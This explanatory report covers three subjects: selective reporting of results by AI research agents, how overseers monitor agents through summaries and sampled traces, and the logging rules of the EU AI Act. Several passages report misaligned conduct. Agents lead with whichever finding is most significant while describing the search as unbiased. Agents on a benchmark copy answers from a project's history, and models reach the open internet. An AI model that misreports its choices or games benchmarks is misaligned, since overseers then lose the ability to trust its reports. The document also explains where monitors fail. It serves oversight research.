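- Corrected p-value: 0.02 × 2.9 ≈ 0.058

The finding is no longer significant at the 5% level.

The corrected p-value is p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀), where a₁ and a₀ are the keep rates, which can be estimated by replay. The same formula gives the share of anomalies in a filtered log.

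### Performance after correction

The team called a corrected result significant only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its p-value was below 0.05. All the tests below used Luna:

| Data | Replays per analysis | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no effect | 240 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Simulated, no effect | 640 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Real data, no effect | 240 | 97.1% | 5.9% |
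| Simulated, employment up 6.2 points | 240 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated, employment up 9.6 points | 240 | 100% | 87.9% |

With 640 replays, Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of favourable replays and 0.31% of the others. The median λ was 19 among analyses that the agent chose again at least once in each group.

A method can achieve a low rate of false findings by rejecting nearly everything, so the last two rows matter as much as the first three. A test planned in advance would have detected the smaller effect 78.8% of the time and the larger one 99.0% of the time. By comparison, the correction misses many real effects, especially modest ones. It automatically treats a finding as not significant if no replay chooses the original analysis again, which happened in 19 of the 99 simulated analyses with no effect.

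The team also checked the method on a simple program whose exact correction they could calculate. The program picked the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The estimated and exact corrections led to the same verdict in 96.2% of 400 datasets with 25 replays in each group, and in 99.8% with 1,000 replays.

### Two published studies revisited

Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents data on 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania from Card and Krueger's classic 1994 minimum-wage study. They asked the agents to lead with the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses they could justify. Luna reported that New Jersey's minimum-wage increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant.

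| Model | Original p-value | λ | Corrected p-value | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 1.72 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 1.79 | 0.051 | 0.058 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 1.98 | 0.053 | 0.062 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.042 |

None of the three GPT findings passes the stricter test based on the upper bound. Sol judged 98.5% of the final analyses from Luna's replays to be methodologically sound, so reading them would not have exposed the selection. The team found it only by comparing the replays, which showed that agents were at least twice as likely to choose a given measure of employment when it produced the most significant result.

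Sonnet showed no sign of selection. In 97.1% of replays, it did not lead with the most statistically compelling result. It recognised the famous study in 18.7% of replays, but λ was still only 1.01 after the team disguised the data. The same model had led with a false finding in 74 of the 100 simulated trials, so whether it selects results depends on the task or the wording of the request.

The second application used survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries. Luna, working for a fictional pro-immigration group, had to examine whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. It tested six outcomes and led with support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". In its log, Luna described the search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but λ was 2.42. Under the stricter test, the p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030. The result remained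 significant, so selection explained only part of the evidence.

### Agents' own corrections

Many of the agents corrected their results without being asked. Statisticians often deal with multiple tests by demanding stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Under the Holm method, for instance, the smallest p-value is multiplied by the number of tests. In the simulations with no effect, the reports that led with a significant result contained the following:

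| Model | Tests the agent counted (median) | Applied a correction somewhere | Opening conceded that the finding fails | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 90 | 58% | 1% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 312 | 100% | 18% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 342 | 100% | 65% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 378 | 96% | 54% | 35% |

The agents always submitted an uncorrected p-value for their main finding, so software that collected these values would have recorded hundreds of false discoveries. People who read the openings would have been misled less often, at least by the Claude models. The amount of searching doesn't explain the differences between models, since Opus counted the most tests and led with the fewest significant results.

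Even a prominent correction would lack a statistical guarantee, because the agents counted only the tests they happened to run. For the guarantee to hold, the list of tests must be fixed before anyone sees the data and must include every analysis the agent might have reported on other data. On the restaurant data, Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In replays on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194, so the size of the correction depended partly on luck.

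Correcting for hundreds of tests would probably remove most false findings, but it also removes real ones. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis every time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 trials and made no correction in the other nine. Thirty of the 49 findings survived, compared with 39 under a correction based on how Sol selected that analysis in trials with no effect.

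### Costs and assumptions

Replay takes a lot of computation. Correcting one p-value from the restaurant study took 3,000 runs of the agent, and the 102 real-data analyses took 24,440 runs in total. That is feasible for a short statistical task, but replaying an InnovationEval project 240 times, at 3,000 processor hours each, would take 720,000 processor hours.

The agent must also choose analyses the same way in small subsamples as in the full dataset, so that the λ measured on the subsamples applies to both. A weak pattern might influence the agent's choice in the full data but disappear in a tenth of it. More replays would only measure the wrong λ more precisely. The agent must also return to the same analysis often enough to be counted, which is unlikely after a request such as "find me something interesting".

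Replay captures any repeated attempts that the agent makes within a single run, but the initial prompt has to stay the same and can't depend on the data. If a researcher reads the first answer, rewrites the request and tries again, replaying the final prompt doesn't account for the researcher's own selection.

Finally, the method relies on agents to describe their analyses accurately, but most of the agent-written papers that Lee and colleagues examined did not match their code. For the restaurant data, Gunsilius and colleagues had Sol judge whether the analyses matched, but Sol compared the agents' descriptions, not their code.

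Researchers who fix the analysis in advance, as trial registration requires, don't need replay, but they give up the freedom to explore. Registration is also harder to enforce when a researcher can privately run a model many times before registering. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore proposes that researchers commit to an analysis that will use a model not yet released.

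### Unreported analyses stay unreported

Replay estimates how strongly the results influenced the agent's choice, but it doesn't recover what the original run left out. Readers can't tell from a λ of 1.72 which other analyses Luna tried on the restaurant data or what they found. Turner and colleagues had the FDA's files, so they could add the missing antidepressant trials and recalculate the average benefit. Replay corrects only the p-value and leaves the estimate of three extra workers per restaurant unchanged, even if selection inflated it.

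In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) instead log the analyses that agents consider. Their m-value measures how extreme a reported result is among the logged results. It is twice the share of logged results that are at least as extreme in the same direction. Gunsilius and colleagues applied it to Luna's immigration finding, using 811 analyses from 60 runs with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts. About 12% of the analyses gave results at least as negative as Luna's, for an m-value of 0.23, so the finding was not unusual among them.

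The m-value depends on which prompts produce the comparison set, and a typical result can still be false if most agents make the same mistake. But the log preserves the other analyses, so a reader can see what they found.

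## Monitoring summaries and sampled traces: what an overseer receives

A log of every analysis helps only if someone reads it, and the overseer of a busy AI system may be responsible for millions of runs. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe one research project in which an agent and its helpers generated almost 13 million tokens. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, used language models to review its evaluation transcripts for cheating because there were too many to read by hand.

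AI companies monitor their own agents in a similar way. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes offline monitoring, in which a separate model reads transcripts and flags suspicious activity for people to examine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended this practice to most of its internal use of agents. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, about 50 runs a week reach human reviewers after a second stage filters out false alarms.

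People judge AI systems from a small selection of what happened. Developers can make the volume of activity manageable by summarising all of it or by storing the full record of only some runs.

### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer by clicking and typing. Some abuse of such a feature is invisible in any single interaction. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website, or may be running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic looks for such patterns:

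1. A language model condenses each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. The prompt asks for the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used.
2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a usage report. The prompt asks for a breakdown of the types of use, an analysis of potential harms and citations to representative interactions.

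The prompt also defines several tiers of harm, with examples, and the model assigns a tier that helps staff decide what to review. The model has instructions to flag overtly harmful use even if no example covers it, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions had not mentioned.

The filter is fairly mild at the first level, because every interaction gets a summary, including the harmless ones. More disappears at the second level, where hundreds of summaries become one report. The breakdown by type of use preserves some description of ordinary activity, but Sumers and colleagues don't say whether it includes counts. Without counts, a reader might learn that a user mostly tests websites and sometimes posts advertisements, but not how often they do either.

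### How Anthropic checked the summaries

Anthropic's staff compared interaction summaries with the originals, using both real traffic and deliberate attempts at misuse. They rated each summary on a four-point scale and found 96% accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough.

Completeness meant capturing all the important aspects of the interaction. A summary that left out 20 uneventful clicks could therefore count as complete. That standard is sensible for finding abuse, but the 98% doesn't measure how well the summaries preserve routine behaviour.

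The usage reports were harder to check. A reviewer read the report first and, if it seemed to show a violation, then read the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The random sample is a good safeguard, since the model that wrote the report also picked the citations. But if a report made a harmful user look harmless, the reviewer would have stopped there. Sumers and colleagues call the reports highly reliable and say they measured precision and recall (the share of flagged users who were harmful, and the share of harmful users flagged), but they give no figures for either. Recall measured this way can't count harmful users whose reports made them look harmless.

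*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapted the method to study how agents change during training. A model summarised each run, cutting it from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condensed each batch of 36 summaries to 10,000 tokens. Across 50 batches, this reduced about 90 million tokens to 500,000. Keeping the batches in order preserves trends, but the prompt for the first summaries emphasised strategic decisions and anomalous behaviour, so a gradual change in routine actions was less likely to reach the model used to find trends.

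Transect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute, includes routine work in its record. It divides a whole run into consecutive phases, has a language model label each one from a fixed list, and links every label to the original text. In the 13-million-token project, most of the labels were for operational work and writing the paper, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. A list of notable events could not have revealed this, because the finding is that something did not happen. The labels can still be wrong. For example, Transect classifies helper agents by what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did.

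### Choosing runs before or after they happen

Storing only some runs is standard practice in software engineering. A request to a large website may pass through dozens of programs, and engineers record its path as a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, part of the documentation for a widely used tracing standard, describes two ways to choose which traces to keep.

Head sampling selects which traces to keep as early as possible, before their outcomes are known. The selection is usually random, at a fixed rate such as 5%. On average, the sample keeps failures and successes in their true proportions, but a 5% rate discards 95% of the failures.

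Tail sampling waits until all or most of a trace is available, then applies rules to decide whether to keep it. It might keep every trace with an error, every unusually slow one, and a small share of the rest. Engineers like it because they seldom need to investigate a request that went well. But holding all the traces until the software decides can take dozens or even hundreds of machines. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) also points out that tail sampling reduces only storage, because the system still has to produce and collect every trace.

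OpenTelemetry says that in high-volume systems a sample of 1% or less can often represent the other 99% very accurately. This holds for common behaviour if the sample is random, but not if it is chosen to favour errors.

### An example with 10,000 runs

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 100 have errors. The software keeps all 100, plus a random 1% of the 9,900 normal runs, or about 99. Runs with errors make up 1% of all runs but about half of the stored sample.

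If the software recorded the 1% sampling rate, an analyst can count each stored normal run as 100 runs (the Horvitz–Thompson correction). The estimated total is then 9,900 on average, with a standard error of √(9,900 × 0.99/0.01), or about 990. This 10% error is small enough for many purposes.

The same sample is much worse at revealing a small change within the normal runs. Suppose that in 50 of them the agent stopped making a backup before it edited a file, and nothing went wrong. There is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that the sample includes none of the 50. There is a 31% chance that it includes exactly one, in which case the weighted estimate would be 100 such runs, twice the true number. The change would have to affect about 300 normal runs for the sample to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

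| Share of normal runs kept | Normal runs stored | Errors as a share of the sample | Standard error of the estimated total | Chance of storing none of the 50 changed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 5% | 495 | 17% | 4.4% | 8% |
| 10% | 990 | 9% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Head sampling with the same storage would keep about 200 runs chosen at random. It would miss all 50 changed runs only 36% of the time, but it would store two errors on average, and 13% of the time it would store none.

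### Thresholds, false alarms and drift

A stored sample can also mislead a developer who uses it to tune a monitor. Suppose a new monitor flags 90% of the runs with errors and 5% of the normal ones. On the stored sample from the example, it will raise about 95 alarms, of which 90 (95%) are correct. On all 10,000 runs, it will raise 585, of which only 15% are correct. A threshold that tested well on the sample would therefore overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. The developer could have predicted this by weighting the normal runs in the sample by 100.

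Published tests show that false alarms are a burden. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from agent safety monitors across four combinations of monitor and dataset. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were raised on safe runs. Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem, because false and genuine alarms received similar scores.

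Reviewers can measure the share of alarms that are false by reading only the alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs that set off an alarm, so reviewers also need the number of safe runs to calculate it. If a monitor raises 250 false alarms, its false-alarm rate is 2.5% among 10,000 safe runs but 0.025% among a million. Estimating how many unsafe runs the monitor misses takes more work, because someone has to read a sample of the runs it did not flag.

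Defining normal behaviour by the runs that a monitor passed is also risky. Yan and colleagues note that these runs differ systematically from the safe runs that the monitor wrongly flagged. A baseline built from the passed runs leaves out unusual but harmless behaviour, and a second monitor trained on that baseline may repeat the first one's mistakes.

Slow drift is harder to see than a sudden fault. Suppose an agent reruns a program's tests in 95% of its normal runs, and this share falls by one percentage point a month. A monthly random sample of 99 normal runs has a standard error of about two points, so a one-point fall is hard to distinguish from sampling variation. After ten months the share is 85%, and a comparison with the first month will probably show the fall. But if the developer compares each month only with the one before, the expected difference is always one point and the drift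 may never stand out. A log that records only errors would not show the drift until the skipped tests began to cause errors.

The examples of the new monitor and the skipped tests are calculations. They show what selection does under the stated assumptions, but not how often overseers of AI agents make these mistakes.

### Measured losses

The best measurements of what sampling loses come from ordinary software. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied Alibaba, which combined head and tail sampling. Over 30 days, 27.17% of engineers' searches for particular traces found nothing because the software had not kept them. On 25 March 2024, for instance, analysts needed traces of certain requests from 21 March, and nobody could have known four days earlier which ones would matter. The study did not measure how many of the missing traces were uneventful or whether their loss led to wrong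 conclusions.

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Gleaner*, tested how the choice of traces affects diagnosis. They introduced 161 faults into a test system, kept 1% of the traces, and gave them to programs that look for the cause of a fault. A sample chosen only for anomalies covered 18% of the system's entry points, the places where users' requests come in, compared with 70% for a random sample. The table shows how often two of the diagnostic programs ranked the true cause first:

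| Traces given to the program | ShapleyIQ | Nezha |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, chosen for anomalies | 35% | 3% |
| 1%, chosen for anomalies within each entry point | 45% | 10% |
| 1%, chosen for variety within each entry point | 57% | 14% |
| 1%, chosen for anomalies and variety within each entry point (Gleaner) | 56% | 19% |
| All traces | 41% | 11% |

ShapleyIQ compares abnormal requests with normal ones, so it needs normal examples from every entry point. It did just as well when the sampler ignored anomalies.

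A well-chosen 1% of the record worked better than the complete record for both programs, which is also evidence against keeping everything. But the task was to find the cause of a known fault, not to estimate how often faults occur.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) shows why ordinary-looking actions by AI agents are worth keeping. On a programming benchmark, some agents copied the correct answer from a project's saved history. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, called one such action "a routine investigation step" until the researchers told it about the problem. A filter that kept only actions this judge found suspicious would have deleted the evidence.

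Hodoscope instead compares groups, such as different models on the same benchmark, and highlights actions that are more common in one group than in the others. A person then decides whether those actions are a problem. On three datasets, a reviewer who followed its ranking would find the first confirmed misbehaviour after one, three or four actions on average, compared with six, 29 or 91 in random order. It also exposed a flaw in another benchmark, Commit0. After the maintainers fixed it, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The method needs a comparison group, and it loses much of its advantage when all groups misbehave equally often.

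### Counters, recorded rates and entries for clean checks

The simplest remedy is to count every run before sampling. Grafana's *Sampling*, a guide for users of its monitoring software, warns that sampled data gives an incomplete picture and explains how to generate separate totals for requests, errors and response times. In the drift example, a counter covering all 9,900 normal runs would detect even the first one-point fall, which is about three times the standard error. But someone has to decide in advance to count test reruns, and a total doesn't show why they became less common.

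A random sample of uneventful runs can help with questions that nobody anticipated, if the software records the sampling rate. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* specifies how to store this rate with each trace. Each trace has a random number between 0 and 2⁵⁶, and the software keeps the trace if the number reaches a threshold. A threshold three quarters of the way up keeps 25% of traces, so each kept trace represents four and has an "adjusted count" of four. Because the rate is stored with the trace, adjusted counts remain correct after an engineer changes the rate. Setting a minimum for each type of task, as Gleaner does for each entry point, would prevent common tasks from crowding out rare ones.

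Explicit entries for clean checks also help an overseer distinguish a check that found nothing from one that never ran. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both a safety filter and its log for contractors who were giving feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had this access. With the filter and log off, an overseer could not tell from the lack of flags whether anyone had made a dangerous request.

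If the log had normally recorded every exchange that passed, the gap would have been obvious, because there would have been millions of exchanges and no results of any kind. The exchanges would have to be counted separately, so that the same setting could not switch off the counter. Anthropic could investigate later only because it had kept the raw transcripts, which it scanned with Claude Sonnet 5.

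Huang and colleagues' system, Mint, is a compromise between a counter and a full trace. It keeps the pattern that each request shares with others, but keeps the particular details only for sampled requests. This cut storage to an average of 2.7% of the original.

### Storage, privacy and reviewers' time

Storage cost is the usual reason for dropping uneventful runs, and it was a good reason at Alibaba, which produced about 20 petabytes of traces a day. At the price Huang and colleagues use, $0.50 per gigabyte per month, keeping one day's traces would cost about $10 million a month.

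Agents' traces are much smaller in total. A run of 250,000 tokens is about a megabyte of text, so storing 10,000 such runs would cost around $5 a month. Storing a 200-byte entry for each of the 133 million contractor exchanges would cost about $13 a month. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* accordingly advises developers not to sample when they trace language models and agents. Storage cost is a weak reason for many agent systems to discard null results.

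Privacy is a more serious objection. Sumers and colleagues warn that having people read unflagged conversations raises privacy concerns, and Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as strictly as to the originals. Random review is especially intrusive because most of the people it affects have given no cause for suspicion. Counters avoid this problem because they contain no text. Companies have more freedom to sample their own agents' internal work than their customers' conversations, although internal transcripts can contain personal information too.

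Reviewers' time is probably the tightest limit. Suppose Anthropic's reviewers picked five of the 50 runs they see each week at random from the unflagged runs, for a total of 260 a year. If none of the 260 were harmful, the reviewers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.2% of unflagged runs were harmful, but a million unflagged runs could still include more than 11,000 harmful ones. Random review is therefore a good way to learn what normal work looks like, but it does not reliably find rare harm.

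Testing a monitor calls for a different mix of runs. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which 95% of the work is routine, 3% is borderline and 2% is defective. A proportional sample of 100 items contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 items of each kind, missing one defect changes the rate by 2.5 points, but the results then need weighting to match the real mix.

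A complete archive doesn't ensure that overseers notice what it contains, either. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which models had reached the open internet. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for closer review. Anthropic had kept the evidence of a January incident but did not find it until August.

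## Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Most developers still decide for themselves what their AI systems record, but the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets a minimum for high-risk systems. Systems can count as high-risk because of their purpose, such as biometrics or critical infrastructure (Annex III of the Act), or because they are safety-related parts of products that EU law already regulates (Annex I). The Act divides the logging duties between the provider, who puts a system on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

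### Which events a system must be able to log

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the text of the main rule. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
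- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer monitor its operation

The word "relevant" makes this rule a salience filter, and which events it filters out depends on the provider's purpose in logging. For the first purpose, a provider might log only faults, alarms and changes to the system. Monitoring also requires a record of ordinary runs, because nobody can calculate a base rate without one.

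The appliedAI Institute takes the broader view in its guidance for engineers, which suggests logging each time a system produces an output (an inference event) and using these logs to detect drift. The Act's recitals, the explanatory statements before its articles, give this view some support. Recital 71 in the Council of the EU's text describes information about how systems perform throughout their lifetime as essential. But Article 12 doesn't specify whether a check that found nothing is a relevant event, so a provider could try to defend a much narrower log.

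### The minimum record for biometric identification

Article 12 lists specific log entries only for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people by comparing their faces, voices or other features with a reference database. One of the European Commission's examples is software that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive. The definition, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.

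The log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use, with dates and times
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which a search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

At least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

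A log that contains only this minimum keeps the input data for every search that led to a match and for no others. Suppose two police forces compare faces from footage recorded near crime scenes with a database of wanted people. In one month, each force runs 40 sessions of equal length and gets 60 matches, of which 15 are wrong. Wanted people appear 55 times in each force's footage, and the system misses them 10 times. The only difference is that Force A searched 50,000 faces and Force B searched 5,000.

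| Measure | Force A | Force B | Can an analyst calculate it from the minimum log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches per session | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Share of matches that are wrong | 25% | 25% | Only by rechecking the matches |
| Share of searched faces that led to a match | 0.12% | 1.2% | No |
| Share of other people's faces wrongly matched | 0.03% | 0.3% | No |
| Share of wanted people's appearances missed | 18% | 18% | No |

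The two logs would look alike, although Force B's system wrongly matches people ten times as often. The second row requires rechecking because the Act's logging minimum includes the names of the people who verified a match but not their verdict.

The log also can't show whether the system works equally well for different groups of people. If 10 of the 15 wrong matches are of women, the system may be worse at recognising women, or the footage may have included twice as many women as men.

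Article 12 doesn't define "use", so how much an analyst can learn from a log depends on how the term is interpreted. The example treats each session as one use. If every search were a separate use with its own start and end, Force A's log would have 50,000 entries and Force B's 5,000, and an analyst could calculate the third row and closely estimate the fourth. That interpretation suits an officer looking up a single photograph, but not software that works through hours of video. Recording the number of faces searched in each session would provide the same totals under either interpretation, without keeping anyone's image. The log still wouldn't show missed appearances, because finding them requires the footage or a separate test with known faces.

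Police who use AI systems to search recordings after the event must also document each use in the relevant police file and submit annual reports on their use of these systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. These records could be used to count all uses, including those that found nobody. However, the reports may combine several deployments and omit sensitive operational data, and the article doesn't specify which figures they must contain. If an authority refuses permission for a search, the police must delete the personal data linked to it, but they could still keep a count of refused searches.

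### Six months of logs

Article 19, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. These retention rules apply only to what the system has logged, so they do not preserve a search it never recorded.

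Six months is too short to reveal some slow changes. Suppose a system's accuracy falls by half a percentage point a month for two years. An analyst with six months of logs would see only about three points of the 12-point total. Monthly totals of correct and incorrect results would preserve the trend after the provider deletes the detailed logs.

Some problems also take longer than six months to discover, as with the January incident that Anthropic found in its transcripts only in August.

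### Monitoring and incident reports

The European Commission's *Article 72* page sets out the provider's duty to monitor a system after its release. The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy. Checking accuracy requires an error rate, which can't be calculated from errors alone, so Article 72 gives providers a good legal reason to count ordinary use as well.

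But the article doesn't explicitly require a count, and the provider may depend on deployers for the data. The article also exempts sensitive operational data held by police. The company that sold the face-search system in the example might therefore never learn how many faces its customers had searched.

Article 73 covers only notable events. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page describes a serious incident as one that leads to:

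- death or serious damage to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or the environment

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, providers must report an incident as soon as they establish that their system caused it or that a causal link is reasonably likely. They must do so within 15 days of when they or the deployer learn of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

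An authority can act on a death without knowing how often the system runs, but it needs that information to compare systems. A provider that monitors its system closely may also find more incidents than a careless one, so more reports don't always mean a more dangerous system.

Reports under Article 73 will not cover all serious incidents. If other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on the provider of an Annex III system, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

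| Provision | What it adds to the record | Does it supply a count of ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, general rule | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Only if the provider treats ordinary runs as relevant |
| Article 12, biometric minimum | Each use, and the input data for matches | Yes for uses, but not necessarily for searches |
| Articles 19 and 26, retention | Nothing, but it preserves logs for at least six months | Only if the log already contains one |
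| Article 26, police searches of recordings | An entry for each use, and annual reports | Yes for uses, in police files |
| Article 72 | Data on performance over the system's lifetime | Not explicitly, though error rates require one |
| Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents | No |

### Reasons for recording less

Data protection is the strongest reason to leave out searches without a match. Force A's system searched 49,940 faces without finding a match, and nearly all belonged to people the police were not looking for. Keeping those images for six months would create a large store of biometric data about people under no suspicion. Recital 69 states that data minimisation, the principle of collecting no more personal data than a purpose requires, applies to AI systems. This is a good reason not to keep the images, but it does not apply to recording how many there were.

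Storage is a more serious problem for video than for the text that most agents produce. A thousand cameras recording at two megabits per second generate about 22 terabytes a day. Storing six months of that footage would cost about $2 million a month at the price used in the Alibaba study. Hourly counts of the faces searched on each camera would take up about 35 megabytes for the same period.

Small firms may struggle to meet even the minimum. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of monitoring and log retention among the gaps that small deployers are likely to overlook. The European Parliament and Council responded to complaints about the burden by allowing smaller firms to use simpler technical documentation and, in many cases, simpler quality management. They left Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged, so small firms have the same logging duties as large ones. For some Annex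 I products, though, the Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 if other EU product law gives equal protection.

The Act doesn't forbid fuller logs. It requires the biometric entries "at a minimum" and retention for "at least six months". A provider could add the total number of searches, the verdict on each match and a random sample of uneventful runs, within the limits of data protection law.

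### Postponed duties and unfinished standards

The logging duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties mainly because technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule.

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of an existing model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so until then a police force could use an existing face-search system without the Article 12 log.

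The postponement did not cover incident reporting, which starts on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear who has to report before then. If authorities enforce the reporting duty earlier, they will receive reports about systems that are not legally required to keep logs.

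The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to ask providers for the total number of uses alongside the number of errors.

Technical standards will influence what most companies log, because a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. Two standards on AI logging are in preparation. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. The European standard, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May.

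Neither standard was finished in June. In September, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page still listed the international standard as a final draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of that standard, less than six months before the first logging duties apply.

According to StandICT.eu's summary, the international standard is designed for use with a risk management system. Choosing what to log based on known risks is sensible, but it can leave out changes that nobody has yet recognised as risky.
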